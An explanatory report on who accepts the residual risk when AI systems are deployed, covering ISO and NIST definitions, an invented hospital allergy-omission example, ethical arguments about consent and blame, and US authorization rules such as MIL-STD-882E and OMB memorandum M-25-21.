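# Who accepted the remaining risks when an AI system was deployed

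## What accepting a residual risk means

Residual risk is the risk that remains after an organisation has applied its safeguards. Every AI system in use carries some. Software that reads X-rays will miss a few fractures however carefully its makers tested it, and a self-driving car will occasionally brake too late. Risk acceptance is a decision to go ahead despite a known residual risk, made by someone with the authority to refuse. Some organisations record this decision with a signature and a date, but in others the system goes live after testing without anyone having made the decision, and people still bear the remaining risk.

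An AI system usually passes through several parties before it affects the people it could harm. The developer builds the model or system. A certifier, where the law or a customer requires one, checks it against a set of requirements before use. The operator uses it in practice, such as a hospital that runs a diagnostic tool from an outside supplier or a benefits office that buys software to sort claims. The exposed people are those who would suffer the harm if it occurred, such as patients, passengers, claimants or bystanders. These roles can overlap, so a company that runs a chatbot on its own model is both developer and operator, and a user who relies on the chatbot's answers is also exposed.

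These parties should include an accepting official, the named person or body whose decision counts as accepting the risk. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) uses the term "risk owner", which its *Risk management* (2021), the final draft of a standard vocabulary, defines as a "person or entity with the accountability and authority to manage risk". Someone can have accountability without authority. A project manager, for example, may have to answer for a system's failures but have no power to stop its launch, so the manager's approval would not be a decision to accept the risk.

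### Who bears the risk that remains

A common reference point for AI is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), a voluntary guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its chapter *Framing Risk* (2023) defines risk as a combination of an event's probability and the size of its consequences, and residual risk as the risk "remaining after risk treatment". NIST adds that residual risk "directly impacts end users or affected individuals and communities". It gives two reasons for writing residual risks down: doing so makes the provider think through the risks of releasing the product, and it tells end users what could go wrong.

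NIST describes residual risk differently in different places, and the differences matter. *AI RMF Core* (2023), a list of outcomes that organisations should aim for, defines it as "the sum of all unmitigated risks". Suppose a filter stops nine in ten harmful outputs. Under that definition, a developer could argue that it has mitigated the risk and has nothing left to list, even though one in ten still gets through. *Manage*, an accompanying page of suggested actions, applies the term to risks that an organisation has chosen to accept or transfer. This would leave out any risk that nobody decided about, which is the kind most worth finding. Defining residual risk as whatever risk remains after safeguards are applied would clearly cover both the harm that a safeguard lets through and the risk that nobody has accepted.

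The same documents address some of the people involved more fully than others. The outcome on residual risk covers risks to "downstream acquirers of AI systems and end users". In a hospital, the acquirer is the hospital and the end user is usually a doctor or nurse, so the patient is neither. Affected communities appear in the outcome on communicating incidents and errors, which applies only after something has gone wrong. NIST also wants teams to communicate about impacts "more broadly", so an organisation that follows the framework could well tell patients earlier, though the framework is voluntary and does not oblige it to.

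NIST leaves the level of acceptable risk to organisations, regulators and the customs of each sector. It defines risk tolerance as an organisation's "readiness to bear the risk in order to achieve its objectives". That definition suits a firm that risks its own money, but it suits a hospital less well, because patients bear the risk of harm. Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acceptable Misalignment* that Article 9 of the EU's AI Act has a similar gap, because it requires developers of high-risk systems to judge the residual risk acceptable but does not fully settle by what principles. In their view, the size of a risk does not settle whether it is acceptable. It also matters which people are exposed, who holds the power to accept the risk, and whether anyone harmed can obtain protection or redress.

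NIST is revising the framework. According to a notice above NIST's *Executive Summary* (2023), the White House instructed the agency in July 2025 to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change. NIST could make those deletions without changing the passages on residual risk.

### Four things that are not acceptance

ISO defines risk acceptance as an "informed decision to take a particular risk". SNIA's *risk acceptance*, an entry in a data-storage industry dictionary, repeats this definition and adds that accepted risks remain subject to monitoring and review. IADC's *Risk Acceptance*, an entry in a glossary for oil-drilling contractors, preserves an earlier ISO wording, which was only "Decision to accept a risk". The newer definition is much narrower. "Informed" means that the official knew what the risk was, and "particular" rules out blanket consent to any risk that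 might arise.

Usage is looser elsewhere. Fraunhofer's *Risk Acceptance*, a collection of official definitions, includes one from the Council of Europe and one from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Council of Europe defines acceptance as a willingness to live with a risk in order to secure benefits, which is an attitude and has no date or signature. Under ENISA's definition, acceptance "concerns the communication of residual risks to the decision makers", so an analyst could meet it by sending them a memo that they never read.

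That memo belongs to risk assessment, which produces an estimate and a comparison. In the usual process, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, analysts estimate how likely and how severe a harm is, and the organisation compares the result with criteria it fixed beforehand. If the risk is acceptable, the organisation can go on to decide about release. If it treats every risk that meets the criteria as acceptable, then whoever set the criteria accepted the risk, perhaps years earlier and for another product. Ziosi and colleagues also find that developers of the most capable AI tend to judge risks one at a time and often leave unstated how the risks add up. An organisation could therefore accept ten small risks without anyone accepting the combined risk.

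A certificate is evidence that a product met a list of requirements when the certifier examined it. If the only requirement is that the developer keep a risk file, the certificate shows that the file exists. The certifier may have no view on whether the remaining risk is worth running in a given hospital, with its own staff and patients. Sometimes the requirements themselves include a decision about how much risk is acceptable. In US aviation, as Ziosi and colleagues note, the Federal Aviation Administration, not the companies, sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. A certifier who checks an aircraft against that figure is applying a decision that a public authority has already made.

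Transfer is harder to distinguish from acceptance, because NIST lists both as possible responses to a risk, along with mitigating it and avoiding it. A developer can transfer either liability or a safeguard. It transfers liability by arranging, through insurance, a warranty or a contract, for another party to pay if harm occurs. This doesn't change the chance of harm, which is why Ziosi and colleagues exclude both transfer and acceptance from what they call mitigation. A transferred control is a safeguard that the developer relies on but leaves the operator or user to carry out, such as an instruction that a doctor must review every output. It can reduce harm only if someone carries it out. International safety standards rank protective measures by how dependable they are, with inherently safe design first and guards and protective devices second. Information for use, which includes a manual's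 instruction to review outputs carefully, ranks last because users might not follow it.

A waiver is a recorded decision to proceed without meeting a requirement. It differs from risk acceptance, which concerns a possible harm rather than a rule. The two often occur together because skipping a required test usually leaves more uncertainty about the risk, but an official can sign a waiver without knowing how much more. A system that meets every requirement needs no waiver but still carries a residual risk for someone to accept.

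### What an acceptance record has to contain

Some definitions require acceptance to be documented. OpenSSF's *Risk Acceptance*, from the glossary of an open-source software security group, defines acceptance as a "clearly documented decision". Under ISO's more lenient wording, spoken approval from the right official would be enough, but a year later nobody could check what it covered.

A usable acceptance record lets a later reader find the answers to eight questions:

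- Which risk did the official accept?
- How large was it?
- Who accepted it?
- With what authority?
- On what evidence?
- Under what conditions?
- Until when?
- Whom did the official tell?

The first answer should describe a harm and who would suffer it; "clinical risk: low" does neither. The answer on size should give a number or a range where anyone has measured it, and state plainly what nobody could measure, which NIST also wants documented. On authority, NIST's *Govern* recommends that organisations document who holds which delegated powers, and warns that unclear chains of command make risk management less effective. Authority may also cover only part of an organisation. For example, the head of one ward may be free to refuse a tool there but have no say over the rest of the hospital.

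Evidence should come with its source, because an operator often inherits it. NIST cautions that developers and operators may measure risk by different methods, and that the developer may not be open about its own. The conditions let a person check a transferred control by stating who must review the output, how often, and what happens if they stop. An end date matters because the system and its surroundings change, and for van Lier and colleagues, acceptability requires that people can revise the judgement. NIST suggests marking each residual risk as accepted, transferred or minimally mitigated, and setting up procedures to disclose it to downstream organisations and people.

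### An invented example: the missing allergy

In a hypothetical example, a hospital's AI tool writes 400,000 clinical notes a year and omits a drug allergy from 1 in every 2,000, or 200 notes a year. Clinicians read each note before signing it, and the developer assumes that they catch 90% of the omissions. The hospital's medical director sees the resulting figure of 20 uncaught omissions a year and signs to accept that risk.

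The sum behind the signature is:

uncaught omissions = notes × omission rate × (1 − catch rate)

400,000 × 1/2,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 20

Now suppose that the clinicians, short of time and used to notes that are nearly always right, catch only 50%:

400,000 × 1/2,000 × (1 − 0.5) = 100

The tool has performed exactly as the developer described, but 100 omissions get through each year, five times the 20 that the director accepted. No one accepted the other 80. Each percentage point drop in the catch rate adds two omissions a year.

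One could object that the director approved the tool, and so took on whatever came with it. The hospital may indeed be liable for all 100. But liability settles who pays, and the director's informed decision was about a risk one fifth the size. Shown the real figure, the director might have signed anyway, or might have paid for a second check by a pharmacist. Nobody put that choice to the director. (The numbers count unsafe notes, not injured patients. An injury also requires that someone prescribe the drug and that no later check stop it, so a careful record would state which of the two it counts.)

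The hospital could easily miss the gap. At a 90% catch rate, clinicians correct 180 notes a year, and at 50% they correct 100. A manager who tracks corrections would see them fall and might conclude that the tool had improved. To find the uncaught omissions, someone has to compare signed notes with a separate source, such as the pharmacy's allergy list. In a sample of 20,000 notes, that comparison would find about one uncaught omission at the assumed catch rate and about five at the real one.

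For the record to match the risk, several people needed to know things they did not. The developer knew that 90% was an assumption, but it needed to learn how clinicians review notes on a busy ward and to tell the hospital that the figure without review was 200. A certifier who had confirmed the rate of 1 in 2,000 would have been right, but needed to make clear that the check did not cover the figure of 20. The director needed a catch rate measured on the hospital's own wards, and the power to pause the tool if that rate dropped. The clinicians needed to know that they were the main safeguard and what to look for, since a missing allergy leaves nothing on the page to correct. Patients needed to know that a note could omit an allergy, so that they could mention it again when someone prescribed a drug. Telling them would not mean that they had accepted the risk, and it would not help a patient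 who arrives unconscious.

| Question | What the hospital signed (invented) | What would have matched the risk (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Which risk | Errors in AI-written notes | Signed notes that lack a patient's drug allergy |
| How large | 20 a year | 100 a year; 200 if nobody reviews |
| Who accepted it | Medical director | Medical director |
| With what authority | Power to approve the purchase | Power to refuse or pause the tool |
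| On what evidence | The developer's assumed catch rate of 90% | A trial on the hospital's wards, with a catch rate of 50% |
| Under what conditions | Clinicians review notes | Clinicians review notes; the pharmacy compares a monthly sample with its allergy list |
| Until when | No date | Six months, or sooner if the catch rate falls |
| Whom the director told | Hospital management | Management, clinicians and patients |

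The director might well have refused if given the information in the right-hand column. A good record ensures that the decision is about the actual risk, but it does not make that risk acceptable.

Knowledge is scattered in real cases too. NIST observes that the people in charge of one stage of an AI system's life often cannot fully see or control the others, and that operators may not realise that their use carries different risks from those the developer had in mind. The division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users is still unsettled. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a November bulletin about a meeting of more than 400 participants on AI incidents (the bulletin's term is "super intelligence"), lists clarifying it as future work.

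Ethical arguments, legal and technical rules, safety cases (structured arguments that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) and developers' own documents mostly concern who should accept a risk and on what grounds. Compliance counts, accident investigations, experiments and studies of exposed people concern what happens in practice. Each kind of source covers only part of the chain from developer to patient. A rule does not prove that anyone followed it, a developer's document may end at release, and an accident investigation begins only after something has gone wrong.

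## Arguments about who may accept a risk for other people

If a patient at the hospital in the allergy example had a severe reaction, it would be hard to say who was responsible. The developer's engineers, the medical director and the clinician who signed the note would all have contributed, but none of them would have chosen the outcome. The hospital also did not settle what entitles one person to accept a risk for another.

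### Many hands

When many officials contribute to a decision in different ways, it is difficult to hold any one of them morally responsible for it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) called this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. Thompson rejected the common solutions of making the person at the top answer for everything or blaming the organisation as a whole, and preferred to judge each person by what they caused and chose.

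Under the usual test, described in *Responsibility for Failures of Government* (Thompson, 2014), people are responsible for an outcome insofar as their acts or omissions helped cause it and they acted neither under compulsion nor in ignorance. By this test, everyone at the hospital has an excuse. The engineers did not know how clinicians review notes on a busy ward, the director did not know the real catch rate, and the clinicians could not spend longer on each note without keeping patients waiting.

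Thompson suggests describing the failure more narrowly, which weakens some of these excuses. It may be impossible to say who caused the patient's reaction but easy to find out who decided to go live without measuring the catch rate. Ignorance is also a poor excuse for a fault that any competent official should expect. The director could have known that busy clinicians skim, though not which clinician would miss which allergy. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise argue that theorists are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible for a joint action. Several people may each be responsible for a different part of what happened.

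Thompson concedes that the harm from a large failure can exceed all the individual wrongs added together. As a remedy, Thompson argues that an organisation should name particular people in advance to watch for defects in how it works, so that everyone knows whom to blame if they neglect the job. Thompson criticises the US commission on the September 11 attacks for avoiding names. Its report used phrases such as "information was not shared", which left reformers unable to tell whose job to change. An acceptance record with the words "the risk was accepted" would have the same fault.

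In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the problem of many hands to computing, where teams build software from parts that other teams wrote. She described three more obstacles to accountability: people treat bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The attitude to bugs matters most for residual risk, because knowing that some errors will remain does not settle whether a hospital should use a particular product.

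### Who decides, who gains and who could be hurt

Naming an official in advance settles who has to answer for a decision, but not whether the official had any right to make it for other people. Ordinary risk analysis is little help with the second question. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* explains that analysts often multiply probability by severity to get a single number. That number stays the same if the harm moves from people who profit to people who do not.

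In 2007 the philosophers Hermansson and Hansson proposed a model with three roles: those who face the risk, those who benefit from it, and those who decide. One person can hold more than one role. Hansson's *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (2018) turned the model into a procedure in which an analyst assigns the roles, looks for troubling combinations, and then weighs risks against benefits for each person. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (2025) applies the procedure to a blockchain technology and highlights two such combinations. Some people decide and benefit without facing the risk, which gives them an incentive to take more of it. Others face the risk but neither benefit nor decide.

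In *Agent-Centred Nuclear Safety Principles for Small Modular Reactors*, Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand (2026) apply the model's seven questions to nuclear power. The questions also work for AI. In *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) imagine a robo-taxi service that carries passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The table gives plausible answers for that service.

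| Question | Robo-taxi service (hypothetical) |
|---|---|
| How far do exposed people benefit? | Passengers get easier and perhaps cheaper travel. Pedestrians benefit if streets become safer and the air cleaner. |
| Is the distribution of risks and benefits fair? | It depends on whether some groups, such as wheelchair users, face more risk than others. |
| Could redistribution or compensation make it fairer? | The operator could lower speeds on crowded streets or pay into a fund for injured people. |
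| How far do exposed people decide? | Passengers choose each trip. Pedestrians have at most a vote in city elections. |
| Do they have all the relevant information? | Only if the operator publishes its crashes and near misses in a form that residents can use. |
| Can anyone not be informed or included? | Young children and visitors passing through. |
| Does the decision-maker benefit from other people's exposure? | Yes, the operator collects the fares. |

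A passenger in a self-driving taxi faces the risk, benefits and chooses to ride, whereas a pedestrian who never takes one faces the risk without choosing it. Porter and colleagues list the city council among the possible beneficiaries, so a council that licenses the service may not be a neutral judge. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand warn that decision-makers who gain from exposing other people to risk may lose credibility. They would place the main responsibility for safety on whoever both benefits from a risky activity and decides to start it.

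Two careful analysts could give the same answers to the seven questions and still disagree about whether to launch, because Hermansson and Hansson left open what counts as fair. The questions are more useful for finding people whom an acceptance record leaves out. For example, the operator and the council might both sign a record that never mentions the pedestrian.

### Consent and fair exchange

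The simplest view is that only the person who would suffer a harm may accept the risk of it. Medicine often follows this rule, since patients hear about the risks before an operation and can refuse it. If it is wrong to injure people without their permission, it also seems wrong to put them at risk without it.

A general rule that everyone exposed to a risk must first agree to it would make ordinary life unworkable. Every driver imposes a small risk on nearby pedestrians, so a single resident could veto all the traffic in a city. *Gain-of-Function Research*, an ethical analysis of experiments that can make viruses more dangerous, sets out Hansson's reply. He holds that everyone has a right not to face risks that others impose, but that this right can be overridden if the exposure is part of an "equitable system for risk-taking" that benefits the exposed person. People let one another drive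 because each of them benefits from the arrangement.

Hansson's condition is stricter than a comparison of total harms and benefits. Suppose robo-taxis cut a city's pedestrian injuries from 100 a year to 70, but injuries to wheelchair users within those totals rise from 5 to 10 because the cars recognise them less reliably. Under Hansson's condition, the overall reduction does not justify doubling the risk to wheelchair users unless they gain something that outweighs the added risk.

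The comparison with driving has limits. Most drivers are also pedestrians at times, so they bear the same kind of risk that they impose. A pedestrian imposes no comparable risk on a robo-taxi company, so the company must offer something else in exchange, such as safer streets. A general promise that AI will eventually benefit everyone should not count, since it could justify exposing anyone to any risk.

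Porter and colleagues avoid the veto in another way. They consider a system ethically acceptable if the people affected "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. A resident who simply dislikes robots could not block the taxis, but a wheelchair user who faces twice the risk and gets nothing in return could reasonably object. The weakness is that the agreement is hypothetical, so a company could decide what residents ought to accept without speaking to any of them, and get it wrong. However, Porter and colleagues want affected people to help write and check the argument for each system.

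Asking people can mean three different things, which are informing them, obtaining their consent and giving them a say. A notice at the railway station informs pedestrians about the taxis but gives them no choice. A passenger who agrees to the terms in an app may be consenting to the ride, provided the terms state the risk and there is another way to get home, but has no influence over how the cars drive. Residents who vote on whether to license the service have a say, but if it is approved, those who voted against it face the risk without having consented to it.

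Even informing people takes more than publishing figures. Widyatmanto and Hillerbrand treat information as relevant if it would change what a person decides or does. By that standard, pedestrians need to know whether the cars can detect someone stepping out from behind a van. The total distance the cars have driven is much less useful to them.

### Who sets the limit

Someone still has to judge whether an exchange of risks is fair. If the developer does, the decision goes back to a party that profits. Two proposals from 2026 would involve other people in that decision.

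Van Lier and colleagues, who write about robots that keep learning after release, require a residual risk to be limited, justified and open to reassessment. A risk is limited if there are credible bounds on the harm. The relevant factors include the probability and severity of the harm, the number and vulnerability of the people exposed, whether the damage is reversible, and whether small risks add up. A care robot that often drops towels might meet this condition, but one that drops patients might not, even if it does so very rarely.

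A limited risk can still be unjustified, for instance if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. Van Lier and colleagues also distinguish acceptance from acceptability. People may put up with a technology because they lack information or alternatives, so the absence of complaints is weak evidence that the technology is acceptable. The researchers would have a group of experts and other stakeholders assess each setting in which a robot might work, then approve the robot, reject it or require further safeguards. Approved robots would work in organisations such as museums and hospitals before anyone could take one home.

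This would give outsiders real influence, but van Lier and colleagues don't say who would oversee the process, and they leave for later how it would apply to systems that aren't robots, such as chatbots. They also don't guarantee a place in the group for the people exposed to the risk, since "stakeholders" could include patients or could mean the hospital's managers.

In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a numerical limit on risk. Before certification, a public authority would set δ, the highest acceptable probability of failure, and ε, the range of conditions the system must handle, such as glare or a scratched camera lens. The developer could help define the conditions but could not choose δ. The developer would then test the system, which would pass only if the upper bound on its failure rate was no higher than δ. They compare this to a speed limit. Some people die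 in crashes even when everyone obeys it, and society tolerates those deaths for the sake of mobility.

A public number has a clear advantage: exposed people can dispute it before launch. A threshold inside a developer's test settings gives them nothing to dispute. But the authority also needs a number that someone can check. For an automatic braking system, Levy and Perl borrow aviation's limit for catastrophic failures, one in a billion per hour. Their method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about how far the average of a random sample can stray from the true average. Even if the test finds no failures at all, showing with confidence 1 − α that the failure rate is at most δ takes this many test images:

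n ≥ ln(1/α) / (2δ²)

At 99% confidence, a limit of 1 in 100 requires about 23,000 images, and a limit of 1 in 1,000 requires 2.3 million. A limit of one in a billion requires about 2.3 billion billion, which would take 73 years on a computer that processed a billion images a second. A tighter formula for pass-or-fail tests reduces the number to about 4.6 billion, provided there are no failures. Someone would also have to convert a limit per hour into a limit per image. Levy and Perl acknowledge that Hoeffding's inequality is conservative, and they present the braking system as a proof of concept, without certifying a real car.

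Their certificate does not cover fairness either, so a car could meet the overall limit and still fail to recognise wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians. Levy and Perl require the authority to choose δ through a public process that it can defend to the people affected, but they do not otherwise specify how it should choose. They report that no major jurisdiction has yet set such limits for high-risk AI.

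### Signatures and scapegoats

Once an authority has set a limit, someone still has to approve each launch. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish has described how people who work with automated systems can be unfairly blamed when those systems fail. Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside, this person absorbs the blame for a failure they had little control over and protects the technology's reputation. The safety driver in Uber's fatal 2018 crash is a well-known possible example, but experiments are needed to find out how readily people assign blame this way.

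The clinicians in the allergy example are in much the same position. A clinician who signs 40 notes a day would come across a missing allergy about once every 50 working days, yet the hospital could produce a clinician's signature for every faulty note. Requiring the medical director to sign as well might only provide a more senior scapegoat. Thompson notes that when political leaders publicly "take responsibility", they usually suffer few consequences, and the search for others at fault often ends there. A compulsory signature could therefore make an organisation less likely to fix what went wrong.

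This is a serious objection to signatures from people without power, and answering it requires more than a signature. Thompson argues that people responsible for a decision need independence and information. An accepting official would need to see the evidence on the risk before deciding and be able to refuse without being punished. The clinicians could not refuse the tool and the director had the wrong figure, so neither signature would have been enough. A company could still formally grant officials the power to refuse and then replace the first one who uses it.

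Software agents, AI programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, add to the difficulty because they can produce work faster than people can review it. In *Software Engineering in the Agent Era*, Wang and Liu (2026) propose that the residual risk be accepted or rejected by a "responsibility anchor", an identifiable person or institutional role with formal authority to make that decision. Under their proposal, agents could write, test and help deploy code but never accept its risk.

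In Wang and Liu's example, agents change an online shop's software so that unpaid orders expire instead of showing as cancelled. The code is simple, but someone has to decide what happens if a payment arrives after the order has expired. If one manager is responsible for orders and another for payments, and neither can overrule the other, both must accept the change, even if twenty more agents are added. Acceptance by the orders manager alone is not enough, even if the work is complete and fully tested.

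Wang and Liu also suggest checking whether someone's authority is real by comparing the written rules, the technical permissions and what people actually do. A programmer who can add code to a product may have no authority to accept its risks, while a compliance officer may have that authority without any access to the code. If the three conflict, Wang and Liu hold that no one can validly accept the risks until someone resolves the conflict. The comparison would help to expose an official who can refuse under the written rules but not in practice.

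Wang and Liu's framework covers authority inside an organisation, so the shop's customers have no part in the decision. It also depends on people having time to decide. A manager who receives hundreds of changes a day from agents may start to approve them unread, and would then be in a moral crumple zone too. Wang and Liu present it as a theory that still needs testing. Finding out how many of the officials who accept risks are free to refuse, whether they read what they sign, and how often any of them has stopped a launch requires evidence as well as philosophical argument.

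## US government rules that require a named official to sign

US federal agencies have worked for years under rules that require an official with formal authority to accept a system's remaining risk before it goes into use, much like the rule Wang and Liu propose. Three sets of these rules can apply to AI. One covers the security and privacy of information systems, another covers accidents involving military equipment, and the newest covers civilian AI that affects people's rights or safety. The rules specify who should sign and what that person should see first, but they are not evidence that anyone signed or read the file.

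### Authorization to operate

Before a federal agency can run an information system, a senior official must formally approve it and accept its remaining security and privacy risk. This decision is called an authorization to operate. Circular A-130, a policy of the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB), requires agencies to follow the process leading to it in NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018). This framework is separate from NIST's similarly named voluntary framework for AI.

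Suppose a benefits agency wants to use an AI tool that flags suspicious claims. The system owner, who is responsible for the tool, chooses and installs security controls such as encryption and limits on who can log in. An assessor then tests whether the controls work and reports any deficiencies. If a system's failure would do more than minor damage, NIST expects the assessor to have no stake in building or running it, although each agency sets its own requirements for independence.

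The owner lists the remaining weaknesses in a "plan of action and milestones", with the planned repairs and the reasons for leaving any weakness unrepaired. This plan goes to the authorizing official with the security and privacy plans, the assessor's report and a summary.

The authorizing official weighs the risk against the agency's need for the tool. A representative may help with the analysis, but only the official can accept the risk, and NIST states that this responsibility "cannot be delegated to other officials". The official can't be the system's owner, according to *800-137*, an anonymous set of notes on the framework. The official must consider risks to individuals, other organisations and the country as well as to the agency. These include risks to claimants whose data might leak, although they have no part in the decision.

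An official who approves the tool sets conditions, such as a limit on the number of users, and normally an expiry date. If the risk is unacceptable and nobody can reduce it quickly, the official must refuse approval, and a system already running must stop. The official can withdraw approval if the owner breaks the conditions.

The resulting record shows who accepted the risk, on what evidence, under what conditions and until when. Few outsiders will see it, because agencies restrict access to files that list a system's weaknesses.

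An agency may drop the expiry date if it monitors the system continuously. The official then reviews the risk at set intervals, or after events such as a breach, and acknowledges that it is still acceptable. Each agency decides how formal that acknowledgement must be. If something goes wrong after the system has changed, an investigator might find a signature only for the original version.

The biggest limitation for AI is that the authorization covers only security risks. The official who approves the benefits tool accepts the risk that an intruder will read or alter people's claims, but not the risk that the tool will accuse honest claimants of fraud, which even a secure tool can do.

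### Reusing another agency's approval

Agencies often want to use a system, especially a cloud service, that another agency has already approved. NIST lets the second agency reuse the first one's file, but the second agency's authorizing official must still make a decision, called an authorization to use. The first official has accepted the risk of running the service, so the second accepts the risk of putting their own agency's information into it. The second official has the same level of responsibility as one who issues a full authorization.

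For example, one agency might approve a cloud chatbot for drafting press releases, and a tax office might then want to use it for letters to taxpayers, where a leak would expose tax records. The tax office's official can rely on the existing tests after considering how old they are, how the setting differs and how sensitive the new information is. If the existing evidence is insufficient, the official can ask for more or the tax office can add its own safeguards.

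FedRAMP, the government's programme for assessing cloud services, is meant to spare each agency from repeating the same tests. Under NIST's rules, its provisional authorization can serve as the first approval, but an agency such as the tax office must still decide for itself whether to accept the risk of using the service.

An authorization to use needs no expiry date and lasts as long as the second agency accepts the risk and the original approval remains valid. The second agency therefore relies on the first to report any significant change. If the chatbot's supplier replaced the underlying model and nobody told the tax office, the tax official's acceptance would still be on file, even though it was based on the old model.

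NIST still listed the 2018 framework as final in May 2026. Congress and the military have made the changes since 2018, which mostly concern speed.

### Military equipment: the size of the risk decides who signs

The Department of Defense has a separate process for accidents, set out in *MIL-STD-882E*, its safety standard for military systems, including their software. Engineers identify each hazard (a condition that could lead to an accident) and try to remove it. If they can't, they reduce the risk and rate what remains by severity and probability.

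Severity has four categories. A catastrophic accident could kill someone or disable them totally and permanently. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability or put at least three people in hospital, a marginal one could cost someone a day's work, and a negligible one would do less than that. (Each category also covers environmental damage and financial loss.) The standard combines these with five levels of probability:

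| Probability over the life of one item | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent: likely to occur often | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable: will occur several times | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional: likely to occur sometime | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote: unlikely but possible | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable: may never occur | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

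The risk level determines who may accept the risk. The program manager, who runs the project, can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to an official at the level of program executive officer, who oversees a group of programs. High risks go to the component acquisition executive, the top purchasing official in a military service or defence agency. The appropriate official must accept the risk before the program exposes people to it.

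A hypothetical self-driving supply truck could run over and kill a soldier. If engineers rate such an accident as occasional, the risk is high and the acquisition executive must decide whether to accept it. If they rate it as remote, the program executive officer decides. If they rate it as improbable, which generally means a chance of less than one in a million, the program manager can accept the risk alone.

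The rating therefore also determines who has a chance to refuse to accept the risk. The lead engineer who assesses the hazards works for the program manager, who is responsible for the project's cost and schedule. If the rating is lower, neither of them has to persuade someone more senior. This is a good reason to have someone outside the program check the ratings, though it isn't evidence that engineers understate the risks.

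For serious and high risks, the standard also requires a user representative of equal rank to the accepting official to formally concur before the official accepts the risk. When the military puts a system into service, the user representative is a command that represents the system's users. For a test, it is the command responsible for the people, equipment and environment exposed to the risk. If the truck's first trial took place on an army base, the command responsible for the soldiers there would have to agree.

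This gives the people exposed to the risk more say than the authorization to operate does, but it isn't individual consent. A commander agrees on behalf of soldiers, who may not know the commander was asked. Civilians who share a road with the truck have no representative, although engineers must consider possible harm to the public when they look for hazards. The standard defines acceptable risk as whatever the appropriate authority "is willing to accept without additional mitigation", with no independent test, so the choice of authority is especially important.

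Programs record every risk acceptance in a log that the standard calls a hazard tracking system. If accident reports or user feedback later reveal a new hazard, or show that a known risk is greater than estimated, someone with the right authority must accept the new or higher risk.

### Which instruction sets these authorities

The list of accepting officials is in a separate Department of Defense instruction, not in the standard, and has moved from DoDI 5000.02 to *DoDI 5000.88* (2020). The three levels and the requirement for user concurrence are unchanged. A presentation published by NDIA (2015), a defence industry association, quotes the list from the older instruction, and AcqNotes' *mil std 882e system safety*, a reference page on defence purchasing, still directs readers there. An amended version of the standard from September 2023, listed in GlobalSpec's *Standard Practice System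 Safety* (2023), refers to the whole DoDI 5000 series, so it does not depend on which instruction contains the list.

The 2020 text was still on the department's website in November 2025, but the surrounding rules have been changing quickly. AFACPO's *New DoWI 5000.02 incorporated into Modernization Process Model v26.04.17* reports that the department, which now also uses the name Department of War, amended 5000.02 on 8 April 2026. AFACPO's *Transition from Program Executive Officers (PEOs) to Portfolio Acquisition Executives (PAEs)* says the Air Force then renamed all its program executive officers "portfolio acquisition executives" from 4 July. Serious risks in the Air Force presumably go to the portfolio acquisition executives, since DoDI 5000.88 refers to a level of seniority.

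The new title comes with a stronger emphasis on speed. The Department of Defense's *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* lets these executives move money and adjust a system's features "to deliver on time and under budget". They may be better able to pay for a safety fix, but they also have more to lose from a delay.

### When software checks are left undone

The risk table is hard to apply to software because engineers can't estimate how often a new program will fail from the history of other programs. MIL-STD-882E instead sets the minimum checks for software by combining the severity of a possible accident with the amount of control the software has. If software could kill someone and nobody would have time to intervene, engineers must analyse its requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests.

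A program that skips any of these checks must treat the gap as a risk. For the truck, the program would have to record a high risk even if no test had found a fault. The program manager must then document whether the program will pay for the missing work or prepare a formal assessment so that the acquisition executive can decide whether to accept the high risk.

This is stricter than an ordinary waiver because the military rule assigns a level to the added uncertainty, and that level determines who must accept it.

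The result still depends on a judgement about human control. If engineers argue that a person must complete each of the truck's commands and that several independent safeguards would catch a failure, the missing checks count as a serious risk, which a less senior official can accept. If the software only offers advice, and nobody needs to act on it to prevent an accident, the missing checks count as a medium risk, which the program manager can accept. An optimistic account of what the operator can do would therefore reduce both the required checks and the seniority of the person who answers for skipping them.

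### Signatures for high-impact AI

*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, a memorandum that OMB issued in April 2025 and numbered M-25-21, addresses harms like the benefits tool's false accusations, which neither of these regimes would deal with. It applies to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Some uses are presumed to qualify, including medical diagnosis, decisions about benefits and the detection of benefit fraud. A use can qualify even if a human makes the final decision.

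The agency must test the tool before use and write an impact assessment. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and when the agency will assess the tool again. An agency reviewer who took no part in development then looks for gaps. The agency must give the reviewer's comments to the person accepting the risk at the time of the decision, and that person must sign.

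This could have helped in the allergy example. A competent reviewer would have asked where the 90% catch rate came from, and the medical director would have received the question before signing. However, OMB doesn't require the signer to answer the reviewer, so an official could accept the risk and leave an objection unanswered, although the objection would stay on file.

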